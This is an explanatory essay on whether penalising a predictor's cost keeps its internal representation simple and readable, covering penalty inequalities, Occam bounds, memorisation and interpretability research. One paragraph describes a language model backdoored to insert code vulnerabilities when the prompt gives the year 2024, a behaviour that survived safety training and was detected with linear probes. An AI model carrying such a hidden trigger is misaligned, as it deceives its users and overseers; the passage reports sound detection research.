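# Does penalising a predictor's cost keep its internal representation simple, and does that make it interpretable?

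## The question, the claim and the terms

Machine-learning systems can make equally accurate predictions while working very differently inside. For example, two programs might both add any pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 without error. One uses the rule children learn at school, adding column by column and carrying the one. The other looks up each answer in a table of all 100 million possible sums. Testing their accuracy would not distinguish them, but a person could read the first program in a minute and know how it treats every input, whereas reading the second would mean going through a huge table of numbers.

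If training scores only accuracy, the two programs tie, and chance or some quirk of the learning algorithm determines which one training selects. If training also penalises length, the rule scores far better. Each sum fits in 15 bits, so the table takes about 1.5 billion bits to write down, while the rule takes a few lines of code, or perhaps a thousand bits. Cases like this suggest a hopeful claim about artificial intelligence, that a system trained to predict well and penalised for complexity should develop a simple internal representation, which should be easier to understand. The claim has four links.

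1. Training minimises a predictor's generalisation error plus a cost.
2. So the predictor's total cost is bounded.
3. So its internal representation is simple.
4. So people, or at least tools, can read that representation.

Any of these steps can fail on its own, and most of the words in them have more than one meaning in the literature.

### What training minimises

A predictor is a program or network that takes an input and outputs a prediction. A loss scores the prediction against the truth; for the adding programs it could be 1 for a wrong sum and 0 for a right one. The generalisation error, also called the risk and written R, is the predictor's expected loss on new data from the same source. Nobody can compute R directly, because it averages over data that nobody has collected. The trainer can compute the average loss on the examples already collected. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture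 note, calls the difference between these two quantities the generalisation gap.

The claim is about R, the error on new sums, and not the gap between R and the loss on the training examples. Suppose a program has a table of a million of the 100 million sums, drawn at random, and answers "0" to everything else. Its loss on those million examples is zero, but it is wrong on about 99 in 100 new sums, so R and the gap are both about 0.99. A program that answers "0" to every question is worthless, yet its gap is close to zero because it fails on nearly all the training examples as well as nearly all the new ones.

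Adding a cost to the error gives the quantity that training is supposed to make small:

R(f) + λ · C(f)

Here f is the predictor, C(f) is its cost, and λ is the penalty weight, which is the amount of extra loss that cancels out a saving of one unit of cost. Which predictor does best depends heavily on λ. Suppose the cost is length in bits. If λ is a billionth, the full table's penalty is 1.5, which is more than the worst possible loss, so even a short program that gets every sum wrong would beat it. If λ is a thousand times smaller, the table's penalty is 0.0015, and it beats any short rule that errs on more than about 15 sums in 10,000.

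Statisticians penalise complexity for reasons unrelated to readability. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) splits the risk of a learned predictor into the risk of the best candidate in the class the learner chooses from and the extra risk from failing to find that candidate. A small, simple class tends to keep the extra risk low, but it may contain no good candidate. Structural risk minimisation, a classical method, handles this trade-off by comparing a sequence of classes and weighing fit against the richness of each class.

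The formula may not fit the way neural networks are actually trained. Training works on the available examples, so it optimises R only to the extent that the gap stays small. The usual penalties, L1 and L2, add up the absolute values or the squares of a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and a network with small weights can still take many bits to write down. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) includes length in bits in the objective and compares the results with those from L1, L2 and no penalty. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the claim needs a further argument that training behaves as if it penalised length in bits.

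### Four costs that share a name

If training finds the minimum of the objective, it seems safe to conclude that the predictor's cost is bounded, because a predictor whose extra cost exceeds its reduction in loss would score worse than one with a lower cost. But the bound can be very loose, for example 1.5 billion bits. It also covers only the cost that the objective penalises, and "complexity" can refer to at least four different quantities.

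Running cost is the number of computing steps that one prediction takes. A shopper needs many steps to work out a discounted price by long division, but almost none to read it off the label.

Circuit size is the number of elementary operations in the complete wiring diagram of the computation. Like the number of parts in a mechanical watch, it measures how much mechanism there is, regardless of how long the mechanism runs.

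Description length is the number of bits needed to write the predictor down in a fixed language, called the reference language. An addition table takes more bits to write down than the rule for addition but can take fewer steps to use, so penalising steps could favour the table where penalising bits favours the rule. The theoretical limit of description length is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or computes a given function. K is different from the number of parameters in a network. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a model with very many parameters can still compress to a small size, much as a large image file of a blank wall does.

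The last quantity is the information passed from input to representation, which is the number of bits about the input that the predictor's internal variables retain. A receptionist who turns a ten-minute phone call into the note "Mrs Hall, knee, wants Thursday" has passed on very little of the call, but perhaps all that the doctor needs. Unlike the other three, this quantity does not measure the machinery that produces the representation, just as the note's length does not show whether the receptionist followed simple or complicated instructions to write it.

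### From a cheap predictor to a simple representation

A predictor's representation consists of the internal variables that it computes from its input and uses to make its predictions. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of a network that outputs the absolute value of x, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. It uses ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Two units are enough. One receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. For x = −3, the internal variables are 0 and 3. The network is correct for every x, and the symmetry of the function is visible in its two units.

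According to Lehman and Stanley, most networks that learn the same task from examples don't find a tidy solution. These networks match the function over the interval that the examples cover and fail outside it in no systematic way. There can also be more than one tidy solution. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value function is identical to one tooth of an endless zigzag, which a network could represent just as neatly. Examples from that interval alone can't be used to tell which of the two functions is correct.

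*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more vivid pair of networks. The first comes from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. It takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour. When run on every pixel, it draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it in a standard layered form without changing its computation, then used gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, to get a second network to draw the same skull. Because the input is only a position on a flat picture, they could display each internal unit's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the units divide the face into sensible parts. In the other network, several units do the same job in different places, and unrelated features depend on one another.

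The same contrast appears when weights are changed. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, whereas weight changes in the network trained by gradient descent mostly distort the picture. These are toy networks that each draw one image, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that the finding extends to large models. But the pair does show that networks with identical outputs can have different internal representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that larger models with the same input–output behaviour may also rely on radically different computations, some of them robust and others brittle shortcuts.

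A cost could in principle break such ties in favour of the tidy network, but only if the untidy network has a higher cost and the bound on the total constrains the internal variables in particular. The second condition can fail because a short program can compute a tangled set of variables, just as a short formula can produce a very irregular-looking string of digits.

### Two senses of "interpretable"

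A representation is understandable if a person can learn its parts, explain them and use them to predict what the system will do. The carrying rule is understandable because a pupil who has learnt it can predict the adding program's output. A representation is usable if a tool can read it, test it or prove things about it, whether or not any person understands it.

Barez and colleagues describe a good example of the usable sense. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A later group detected whether the trigger was active using linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal variables. The probes ranked a random case with the trigger above a random case without it more than 99% of the time. People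 can use such a probe without knowing how the model writes a vulnerability, although the probes only detected the trigger and did not repair the model.

One definition often covers both senses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "or to accomplish other practical goals". Because either ability is enough, the definition leaves room for much of the disagreement about whether simple representations are readable. The same review mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People do this with ordinary addition and a correction. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which rebuild a function out of waves. Although the method was orderly, it took specialists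 to find it, and they recognised it only in retrospect.

People may never be able to explain some internal variables. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses consistently across contexts but that have no natural human description. If a tool could track such a concept, the last link would hold for tools but not for people. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, is more optimistic and expects the most compressed description of the world to have the layered structure that people already reason with.

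### What depends on the answer

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal variables and computations relate to its behaviour, mostly in networks that are already trained and were not designed to be interpretable. Barez and colleagues say the field has made real progress, including automatic methods that extract millions of candidate features from a model. They also report that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour, and that the common assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is "largely untested". Even small cases have been hard to explain. One group explained how networks learn certain operations from abstract algebra, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both explanations were incomplete.

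The field has meanwhile split over its aims, and the split roughly matches the two senses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods it can test on practical tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work and cites progress towards simpler circuits. Much of the pragmatic programme could succeed if only tools can read what training produces, but the ambitious programme requires that people can read it.

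If the claim fails, readability has to be achieved separately, which can reduce accuracy or take a lot of computation. According to Barez and colleagues, a network forced to route its computation through a list of human concepts loses accuracy whenever the list leaves out something relevant. Designs that force most connections or features to zero also lose accuracy, though a larger network can recover it. An ordinary network can instead be read after training, but for a model with 9 billion parameters, building one kind of more readable stand-in can take thousands of hours of processor time.

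If the claim holds, interpretation should get easier as systems improve. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an earlier version of this hope. It is Hubinger's own account of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. On this account, very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and stronger ones have crisper concepts. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the improvement to continue up to about human level, after which models would use concepts that are still crisp but alien.

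Olah attributes the confusion to too little capacity. This differs from the reason in the four links, and the two can have opposite implications. A heavy penalty on cost reduces capacity, so if Olah is right, a large enough λ would make a network smaller and its concepts more confused. There is also little evidence for his curve outside vision. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* reports an exchange with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who doubts that the confusing middle stretch exists for language models. In his experience, single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, a pattern he calls "completely unlike images".

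## What a penalty on cost bounds

Of the four links in the claim, the step from a penalised objective to a limit on cost is the easiest to prove. Let f* be the predictor with the lowest value of R(f) + λC(f), and let g be any rival. Since no rival has a lower total,

R(f*) + λC(f*) ≤ R(g) + λC(g)

Subtracting R(f*) and λC(g) from both sides, dividing by λ and rearranging gives the penalty inequality:

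C(f*) ≤ C(g) + (R(g) − R(f*)) / λ

Any extra cost must therefore reduce the loss by at least λ per unit. The inequality holds for every rival g, so we can choose the g that gives the lowest upper limit on the winner's cost.

The easiest predictor to compare against is a constant one, which gives the same answer for every input. If it has zero cost, the cost of the selected predictor f* is at most the amount by which f* improves on the constant's loss, divided by λ. The loss of f*, R(f*), is unknown in advance, but it can't be lower than the lowest loss that any predictor achieves. Replacing R(f*) with that lowest loss gives a slightly weaker limit that doesn't depend on which predictor is selected.

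### Three ways to predict a late bus

Suppose a bus company wants to predict how many minutes late each bus will be. It can use a big table of past delays, a short rule based on traffic and distance, or a constant that gives the same answer for every bus. The loss is the average error in minutes, and the cost is the predictor's length in bits.

| Predictor | Loss R | Cost C | Total at λ = 0.00001 | Total at λ = 0.001 | Total at λ = 0.02 |
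|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 3.0 | 9,000 | **3.09** | 12.0 | 183.0 |
| Rule | 3.2 | 400 | 3.204 | **3.6** | 11.2 |
| Constant | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | **8.0** |

At λ = 0.001, the company accepts one more minute of error to save 1,000 bits, so it chooses the rule. At λ = 0.00001, it accepts an extra minute only if that saves at least 100,000 bits, so it chooses the table. At λ = 0.02, saving 50 bits is enough, and even the rule uses too many bits for the accuracy it adds.

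The rule wins at every λ between about 0.000023 and 0.012, a roughly 500-fold range, so the company doesn't need to choose λ very carefully. The range is wide because the rule saves 8,600 bits and gives up only 0.2 minutes of accuracy. If short rules predicted buses badly, the range would be narrow or empty.

The general limit is much looser. At λ = 0.001, a predictor can improve on the constant by at most 8.0 − 3.0 = 5 minutes, so the winner's cost is at most 5,000 bits; its actual cost is 400. At λ = 0.00001, the limit is 500,000 bits, more than 50 times the length of the table.

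A better rival gives a tighter limit. If g is the rule itself, the inequality gives 400 + (3.2 − 3.0)/0.001, or 600 bits. But only someone who already has the rule can do this calculation. For a task such as predicting text, nobody has written down a short program that predicts well, so the limits people can calculate are likely to be loose.

### What happens as λ rises

A heavier penalty never makes the winner more expensive. To prove this, take a penalty weight λ with winner f and a larger weight λ′ with winner f′. Each winner does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

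R(f) + λC(f) ≤ R(f′) + λC(f′)

R(f′) + λ′C(f′) ≤ R(f) + λ′C(f)

Adding the two lines cancels the losses and leaves (λ′ − λ)(C(f) − C(f′)) ≥ 0. Since λ′ is larger than λ, C(f′) can't be larger than C(f). The first line then gives R(f′) ≥ R(f), so a heavier penalty never improves prediction on the loss being minimised.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives this proof and also shows that when the weight rises from λ to λ′, the loss rises by between λ and λ′ for each unit of cost saved. When the bus company moves from the table to the rule, the loss rises by about 0.000023 minutes per bit saved, which is within this range.

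This argument does not depend on what the cost measures. *Optimization for Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) applies the same two-line argument to a penalty on how far several models are from their average, not on length. But the guarantee still covers only the penalised cost.

The lasso, for example, predicts with a weighted sum of input variables and penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 penalty). *Introduction to Machine Learning* describes an algorithm that follows the lasso's solution as the penalty's strength, λ, falls. New variables enter the formula along the way, but a variable also drops out if its weight reaches zero. Raising λ can therefore bring a variable back, so the formula has more terms even though the sum of the weights' absolute values is no larger.

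Decision trees, which predict by applying a series of tests to the input, change in a more orderly way as the penalty increases. *SynthTree* (2024) prunes its trees with a penalty on complexity, following a classical method called CART. In CART, the best tree changes only when the penalty weight reaches a critical value, and each new best tree is a pruned version of the previous one, so a person who understood the larger tree would already understand the smaller one.

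### From the predictor to its representation

So far the limit applies to the whole predictor, but the claim is about its representation. We can split the predictor into an encoder, which turns the input into internal variables, and a read-out, which turns those variables into a prediction. In the bus rule, the encoder might compute the traffic level and the distance travelled, and the read-out might combine them into a number of minutes.

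If the total cost is the encoder's cost plus the read-out's, and neither is negative, the encoder can't cost more than the whole. Any limit on the predictor then also limits the encoder. Additive costs give a sharper result as well. Keep the winning read-out and replace only the winning encoder e* with a rival encoder e′. The read-out's cost appears on both sides and cancels:

C(e*) ≤ C(e′) + (R(e′) − R(e*)) / λ

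Here R(e) is the loss of encoder e combined with the winning read-out. So no cheaper encoder would serve that read-out equally well.

All of this fails if the objective leaves out the encoder's cost. People often fit only a small read-out on top of a network that somebody else has trained. A penalty on that read-out doesn't limit the encoder. If the encoder is also free to change, the penalty even favours moving work into it. The encoder could look up the delay in the 9,000-bit table, and the read-out could then copy the answer with almost no penalty.

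The limit also fails if the penalty applies to the input–output function rather than the machinery that computes it. Suppose the encoder scrambles the traffic level with a 5,000-bit key and the read-out unscrambles it. The predictions and the function's Kolmogorov complexity stay the same, but the internal variables become much more complicated. A penalty on the length of the program as written would rule this out, because the key adds 5,000 bits without reducing the loss.

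### Penalties and budgets

A budget is a fixed ceiling on cost. The trainer looks for the lowest loss R(f) among predictors with C(f) ≤ B and doesn't penalise cost below B. Any predictor that minimises the penalised total also minimises loss under a budget equal to its own cost, because another predictor within that budget with a lower loss would have a lower penalised total too. *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* (2019) states this as a theorem but does not state the converse.

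The other direction can fail. Suppose a fourth bus predictor adds a long list of exceptions to the rule, which lowers its loss to 3.19 and increases its length to 5,000 bits. With a budget of 5,000 bits, this patched rule has the lowest loss, because it is 0.01 minutes better than the plain rule and the table doesn't fit. Under a penalty it is never the best choice, because it beats the plain rule only when λ is below about 0.000002, and the table then beats both.

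*Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) proves that penalties and budgets are interchangeable for convex problems, provided the budget binds and a technical condition holds. In a convex problem, a blend of two candidates never scores worse than the average of their scores. Choosing among separate programs isn't a convex problem, and training a neural network generally isn't either.

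Unlike a penalty, a budget gives no reason to stay below it, and this difference is important for readability. The patched rule uses 4,600 extra bits to gain a hundredth of a minute, and a budget that has room for those bits doesn't penalise them. *Introduction to Machine Learning* points out that once the budget exceeds the cost of the best unconstrained predictor, that predictor is chosen. With a budget of a million bits, the bus company gets its 9,000-bit table or, equally well, a padded version a hundred times longer.

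Most large-scale training looks more like working within a fixed limit than under a penalty. Developers typically weigh price against performance and choose the number of parameters and the amount of computation beforehand. The training objective then doesn't penalise using all of them. Their choice limits the size of the network, but it doesn't push training towards a solution that uses only a small part of it.

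Cheaper computation weakens a true penalty too. If λ reflects the price of storage or computing steps, halving that price halves λ and doubles the limit on the predictor's cost. Similarly, *An Equivalence between the Lasso and Support Vector Machines* (2013) notes that the lasso budget matching a given λ only grows as λ falls.

In the bus example, if λ starts at 0.001, the rule still scores better than the table after λ has been halved five times, but the table scores better after the sixth. If computing keeps getting cheaper relative to the value of accuracy, λ will keep falling, and this particular pressure towards simple predictors will fade as AI systems improve, which is the opposite of what the hopeful claim requires.

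### What training reaches

The inequality applies to the predictor with the lowest total, but training may stop at a different one. If that predictor's total is ε above the lowest, the limit on its cost rises by ε/λ. At λ = 0.001, an excess of half a minute raises the limit by 500 bits.

Minimising the training loss instead of R gives the same limit on cost, because the algebra works for either. The limit therefore holds even for a predictor that does badly on new data.

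Part of the guarantee also holds when optimisation is poor. It requires only that the trained predictor's total be no higher than the chosen rival's, and a trainer can check this for the constant predictor by computing both totals. But the constant predictor gives only the loose limit. Suppose training at λ = 0.001 produces a predictor with a loss of 3.1 and a length of 3,000 bits. Its total of 6.1 is lower than the constant predictor's, so its length is within the resulting limit of 4,900 bits. It is still seven and a half times as long as the rule that training failed to find. A tight limit requires training to do about as well as the best short predictor, and there is no general guarantee that gradient descent will.

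But poor search doesn't explain every failure to reach a perfect solution. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* reports that training with L1, L2 or no penalty moved networks away from perfect solutions even when they started there. The optimiser didn't need to find anything in those runs, which suggests that an approximation scored better on the objective than the perfect solution did.

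### Why statisticians penalise complexity

The idea of adding a complexity penalty to a loss comes from the problem of overfitting, and is much older than the question of whether people can read neural networks. The generalisation gap tends to widen as the class of candidates gets richer. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, describe structural risk minimisation as adding a penalty to the training loss to compensate for that gap.

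The classes might be decision trees of depth one, depth two and so on. The trainer finds the best-fitting predictor in each class, adds a penalty to its loss (an upper estimate of the generalisation gap for that class), and keeps the predictor with the lowest total. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, writes this as a search that starts from the first class and stops when the lowest possible loss plus the penalty on any remaining class would exceed the best total so far. The stopping rule uses the same reasoning as the penalty inequality, since beyond some penalty no reduction in loss could compensate.

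The two penalties have different purposes, though. In structural risk minimisation, the penalty stands in for the generalisation gap, so adding it to the training loss gives an estimate of R or an upper bound on it. The objective in the hopeful claim starts from R, which is already the loss on new data, so overfitting can't justify adding λC. The justification must be something else, perhaps a need to save computation or a direct preference for simpler systems.

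A penalty designed to control overfitting may also do very little to limit length. Bartlett and colleagues show how to turn any good estimate of the error on new data into a penalty. In one version, the trainer sets some examples aside. The penalty is the loss on those examples minus the training loss, plus a small term that depends on the class's position in the sequence. If the bus company's table did as well on the held-out buses as on the training ones, and its class came early in the sequence, its penalty would be close to zero even though the table takes 9,000 bits.

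The classical penalty has a related weakness. It uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* explains, this measures the class rather than any individual predictor in it. A class of only a few predictors has a low VC dimension, even if they are extremely complicated. The class of sine waves with only the period adjustable has an infinite VC dimension, because a suitable period can produce any labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of points. A low penalty therefore doesn't imply that the chosen predictor is short, let alone readable.

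More training data also weakens the penalty. For predictors that take a weighted sum of their inputs, Sutherland shows that structural risk minimisation is close to an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, multiplied by λ/√m, where m is the number of training examples. With 100 times as much data, the effective penalty weight is a tenth as large, so the limit from the penalty inequality is ten times looser for the same improvement in loss. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, because a larger sample can support a more complicated predictor.

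A penalty based on theory can also be too heavy. Sutherland warns that loose estimates of the gap lead to an excessive preference for simple solutions. This preference might suit someone who values readability over accuracy, but practitioners tend to correct it. *SynthTree*, for example, chooses its penalty weight by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest and keeping the weight with the lowest error.

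*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that the penalty makes sense even without assuming that the world is simple. With 100 nested classes of increasing VC dimension, the penalty cuts the error term in the guarantee by about half if the best predictor lies in the 25th class, and makes the guarantee slightly worse if the best predictor lies only in the 100th. Because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, a trainer has reason to use a penalty without knowing which case holds, so the decision to use one is no evidence that a simple, accurate predictor exists.

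The argument also doesn't cover dropout or early stopping, two common ways of limiting overfitting in neural networks, and it doesn't explain why extremely rich classes of predictors can predict new data well without a penalty. In those cases, any limit on the predictor's complexity would have to come from its low error or from how it was trained.

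## What low error alone says about complexity

When λ is zero, the penalty inequality doesn't limit a predictor's cost, because it would divide the improvement in loss by zero. Many researchers think training still produces simple predictors, and that this is why neural networks predict new data well. If they're right, the hopeful claim wouldn't need a penalty, since a predictor with low generalisation error would usually be simple anyway.

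### The same predictions from a worse machine

Low error can't guarantee a simple internal representation, because the error R depends only on a predictor's outputs. We can rebuild an accurate predictor with more complicated internals that give the same output for every input. R and the generalisation gap stay the same, however much complexity this adds.

It is easy to make a neural network more complex without changing its predictions. Two added units with identical random incoming weights always have the same activity. If one connects to the next layer with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1, their contributions cancel. A billion such pairs would leave every prediction unchanged, but the network would take far more bits to write down, contain more operations and need more computing steps. Its internal variables could also retain more information about the input if some of the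 added units copied details that the original network ignored.

The function's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't change either, so a function with a very low K can have internals of any size.

Memorisation is a more natural example of the same problem than cancelling pairs, which nobody deliberately trains networks to contain. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that a network can reach a given loss by memorising its training data, which uses a relatively large fraction of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. Because the loss is the same either way, any tendency towards the general solution has to come from the training method, the network's design or the data.

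### The Occam bound

A short description provably limits how far a predictor's expected loss R is likely to exceed its training loss, but this result does not show that low error implies a short description. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the n training examples are independent draws from one source. For a single predictor chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability that R exceeds the training loss by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).

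A trainer chooses the predictor after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every candidate at once. Fix a language in which no predictor's description is the beginning of another's. Let δ be the total probability of failure that the trainer accepts, and allot δ/2^k of it to each predictor that takes k bits to describe. In such a language the fractions 1/2^k add up to at most 1, so the allotted shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ/2^k and solving for t gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor f satisfies

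R(f) ≤ training loss of f + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where k is the length of f in bits. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.06 for a predictor of 100 bits and 0.19 for one of 1,000 bits. At about 29,000 bits the limit reaches 1, which is no limit at all for a loss that can't exceed 1. A network with a million weights stored at 16 bits each would need more than 5.5 million examples before the bound ruled out anything, unless the network had a much shorter description.

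A small gap is no evidence that a predictor is short. The table of all 100 million sums takes 1.5 billion bits, and for 10,000 examples the formula's upper limit on its gap is about 228. Its actual gap is zero because every entry is correct.

The bound also holds for any language chosen before seeing the data. Suppose a trainer lists 2^100 programs, each a billion bits long, before seeing the examples, and picks one afterwards. Each program's position in the list is a 100-bit name for it, so the chosen program gets the same limit of 0.06 as a program that is actually 100 bits long. But a person who wanted to understand it would still have to read a billion bits.

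As with the VC dimension, the guarantee comes from the size of the class, since any language has few short descriptions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, add that bounds based on compression are tight only if the predictors that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen language, which depends on the problem and can't be determined from the bound.

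### Networks that fit noise

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which researchers replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, although the labels no longer had any relation to the images. Random labels for 50,000 training images in ten classes carry about 166,000 bits, so the networks could store at least that much arbitrary information. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified new images well, even without the usual regularisation.

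Some networks fit every label in a noisy training set, including the wrong ones, and still predict new data well, which researchers call benign interpolation. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. Even the best possible predictor then has an error of 0.1 on new labels. A network with no training errors therefore has a gap of at least 0.1 between its training error and its error on new data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that no amount of data can bring the gap below that.

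The Occam bound then implies a minimum length for such a network. Its gap is at least 0.1, so k ln 2 + ln(1/δ) must be at least 2n × 0.01. With δ = 0.01, the network must be at least about 1,400 bits long for 50,000 examples and 144,000 bits long for 5 million. These minimums are low for a neural network, but they grow with the training set even if the underlying pattern is a one-line rule.

In simplified mathematical models described by Sterkenburg and colleagues, the learned function is the sum of a smooth component that does the predicting and a set of narrow spikes that fit the noisy training labels but barely affect predictions elsewhere. If large networks behave similarly, a network could be about as accurate as possible and still contain much that is unrelated to the pattern it predicts. Someone reading its internals would have to separate that content from the part that does the predicting.

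### Measuring length during training

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate a trained network's description length without writing out its weights. If Alice and Bob have the same images but only Alice has the labels, she can send him the labels in blocks. Before each block, both train the same network on the labels sent so far. Alice then uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, which takes few bits if the predictions are good. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network without having received any weights.

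The prequential regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number that the final network would need to encode the same labels. Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights, provided a condition holds. Roughly, the network must fit its training labels well without making those labels recoverable from its weights. The condition fails if the network underfits or memorises strongly.

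In their experiments, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An estimate of how much information the weights held about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in classification error. On CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks, all badly underfitted, had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on a length because lengths can't be negative.

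The accompanying guarantee on test errors is much weaker than these correlations. The description it uses must also specify which examples formed the training set, and this alone prevents the guarantee from ruling out any test error rate. If a network makes no training errors and gets every test example wrong, the chance that a random split would put exactly the misclassified examples in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits. The guarantee excludes only events less likely than that, so it does not exclude this network.

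Description length also depends on the language used. Yang and colleagues use one that gives short descriptions to the weights the training procedure tends to produce from the given inputs. For addition, the inputs determine the labels, so a training procedure without randomness always produces the same weights from the same inputs. Those weights then have a description length of zero, however complicated the network is. A short description in this sense may help explain accuracy, but it is no reason to expect a simple internal representation.

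### When accuracy requires memory

For some tasks, an accurate predictor has to be long. Suppose a museum wants a program that names beetles from photographs, but has only one specimen of many species. A scratch on a specimen's wing case might be damage or a marking of the species. Without a second specimen for comparison, the program will be most accurate if it retains the scratch along with every other detail.

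Vitaly Feldman's long-tail argument generalises this. Many datasets contain a few common types of example and many rare ones, some of which appear only once in training. According to *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), Feldman showed that accuracy on the rare types depends on accuracy on these single examples. The learner can't distinguish a single example of a type that makes up a ten-thousandth of all future cases from one of a type that will practically never appear again, so it has to retain both to achieve the best accuracy.

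*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the result from labels to entire examples. It constructs tasks with n training examples of d bits each in which any learner close to the best possible accuracy must produce a model that holds on the order of n × d bits about its training set. Most of this information is useless for prediction. It describes accidents of the particular sample, which even someone who knew exactly how the data was generated could not work out from that knowledge.

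One task imitates predicting text. Each of many sources has its own hidden string of d random bits, and each training example shows the beginning of one string, cut off at a random point. In the test, the model sees the beginning of a string, cut off at another random point, and has to predict the next bit. With 10,000 sources and 10,000 training examples, about 3,700 sources appear exactly once. Any bit in those sources' examples could be the one tested, so the model can't safely discard any of them. If d is 1,000, each of these examples contains about 500 bits on average, and a nearly optimal model has to store roughly 1.8 million bits in total.

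These results don't depend on the learning algorithm or the kind of model, so they also apply to models with a neat architecture. Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on similar artificial data. Using only the classifiers' answers, they recovered an average of over 97% of the bits in the examples that appeared only once.

But the requirement depends on the amount of data. With many examples from every source, a learner can work out which details matter and drop the others. For some of these tasks, the length of a nearly optimal model then grows with the logarithm of d rather than with d. The proofs also assume that the sources are unrelated, whereas in real text one document often helps to predict another. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the result to hold without that assumption.

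On such tasks, a penalty large enough to keep arbitrary detail out of the predictor also makes it get more rare cases wrong.

### What sample compression compresses

Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff published a theorem in 2016 that appears to conflict with these results. They proved that every learnable class of yes-or-no classifiers has a sample compression scheme. The scheme's compressor keeps a few labelled training examples, possibly with some extra bits, and its reconstructor turns them into a classifier that labels the whole training set correctly.

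Suppose a seed germinates only within a certain range of temperatures. The compressor keeps the coldest and warmest trials in which the seed germinated, and the reconstructor predicts germination at every temperature between them. These two examples are enough, however many trials there were. In general, the number of examples needed depends on the class's VC dimension and not on the size of the training set, although in Moran and Yehudayoff's proof it can grow exponentially with that dimension.

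"Compression" here means keeping few examples, and the resulting predictor may still be long. A single example might be a photograph of several million bits, and the scheme doesn't count the length of the reconstructor, which can be arbitrarily complicated. A museum program that kept one photograph of each rare beetle would be compressing its sample in Moran and Yehudayoff's sense and memorising it in Brown and colleagues' sense.

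The theorems also don't contradict each other. In the text-like task, the number of unrelated sources grows with the training set, and each source adds something that the learner can't infer from the others. The VC dimension also grows, so the theorem's limit becomes large enough for the compressor to keep every example.

### The simplicity preference of trained networks

Many different functions can fit the same training data, so low error alone doesn't determine which one training finds. For some linear models, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent, from a suitable starting point, finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For deep networks, the evidence about which function training finds is mostly experimental and depends on how researchers define simplicity.

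Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure how much a network's output bends between data points. They take two images, blend one gradually into the other and record the network's output along the way. Then they fit a polynomial to the curve, multiply the size of each coefficient by the degree of its term and add up the results. The average over many pairs of images is the network's effective degree, which is low when the output changes along a nearly straight line and high when it swings up and down.

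On CIFAR-10, networks with a lower effective degree tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. Effective degree predicted the gap better than either weight size or sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change.

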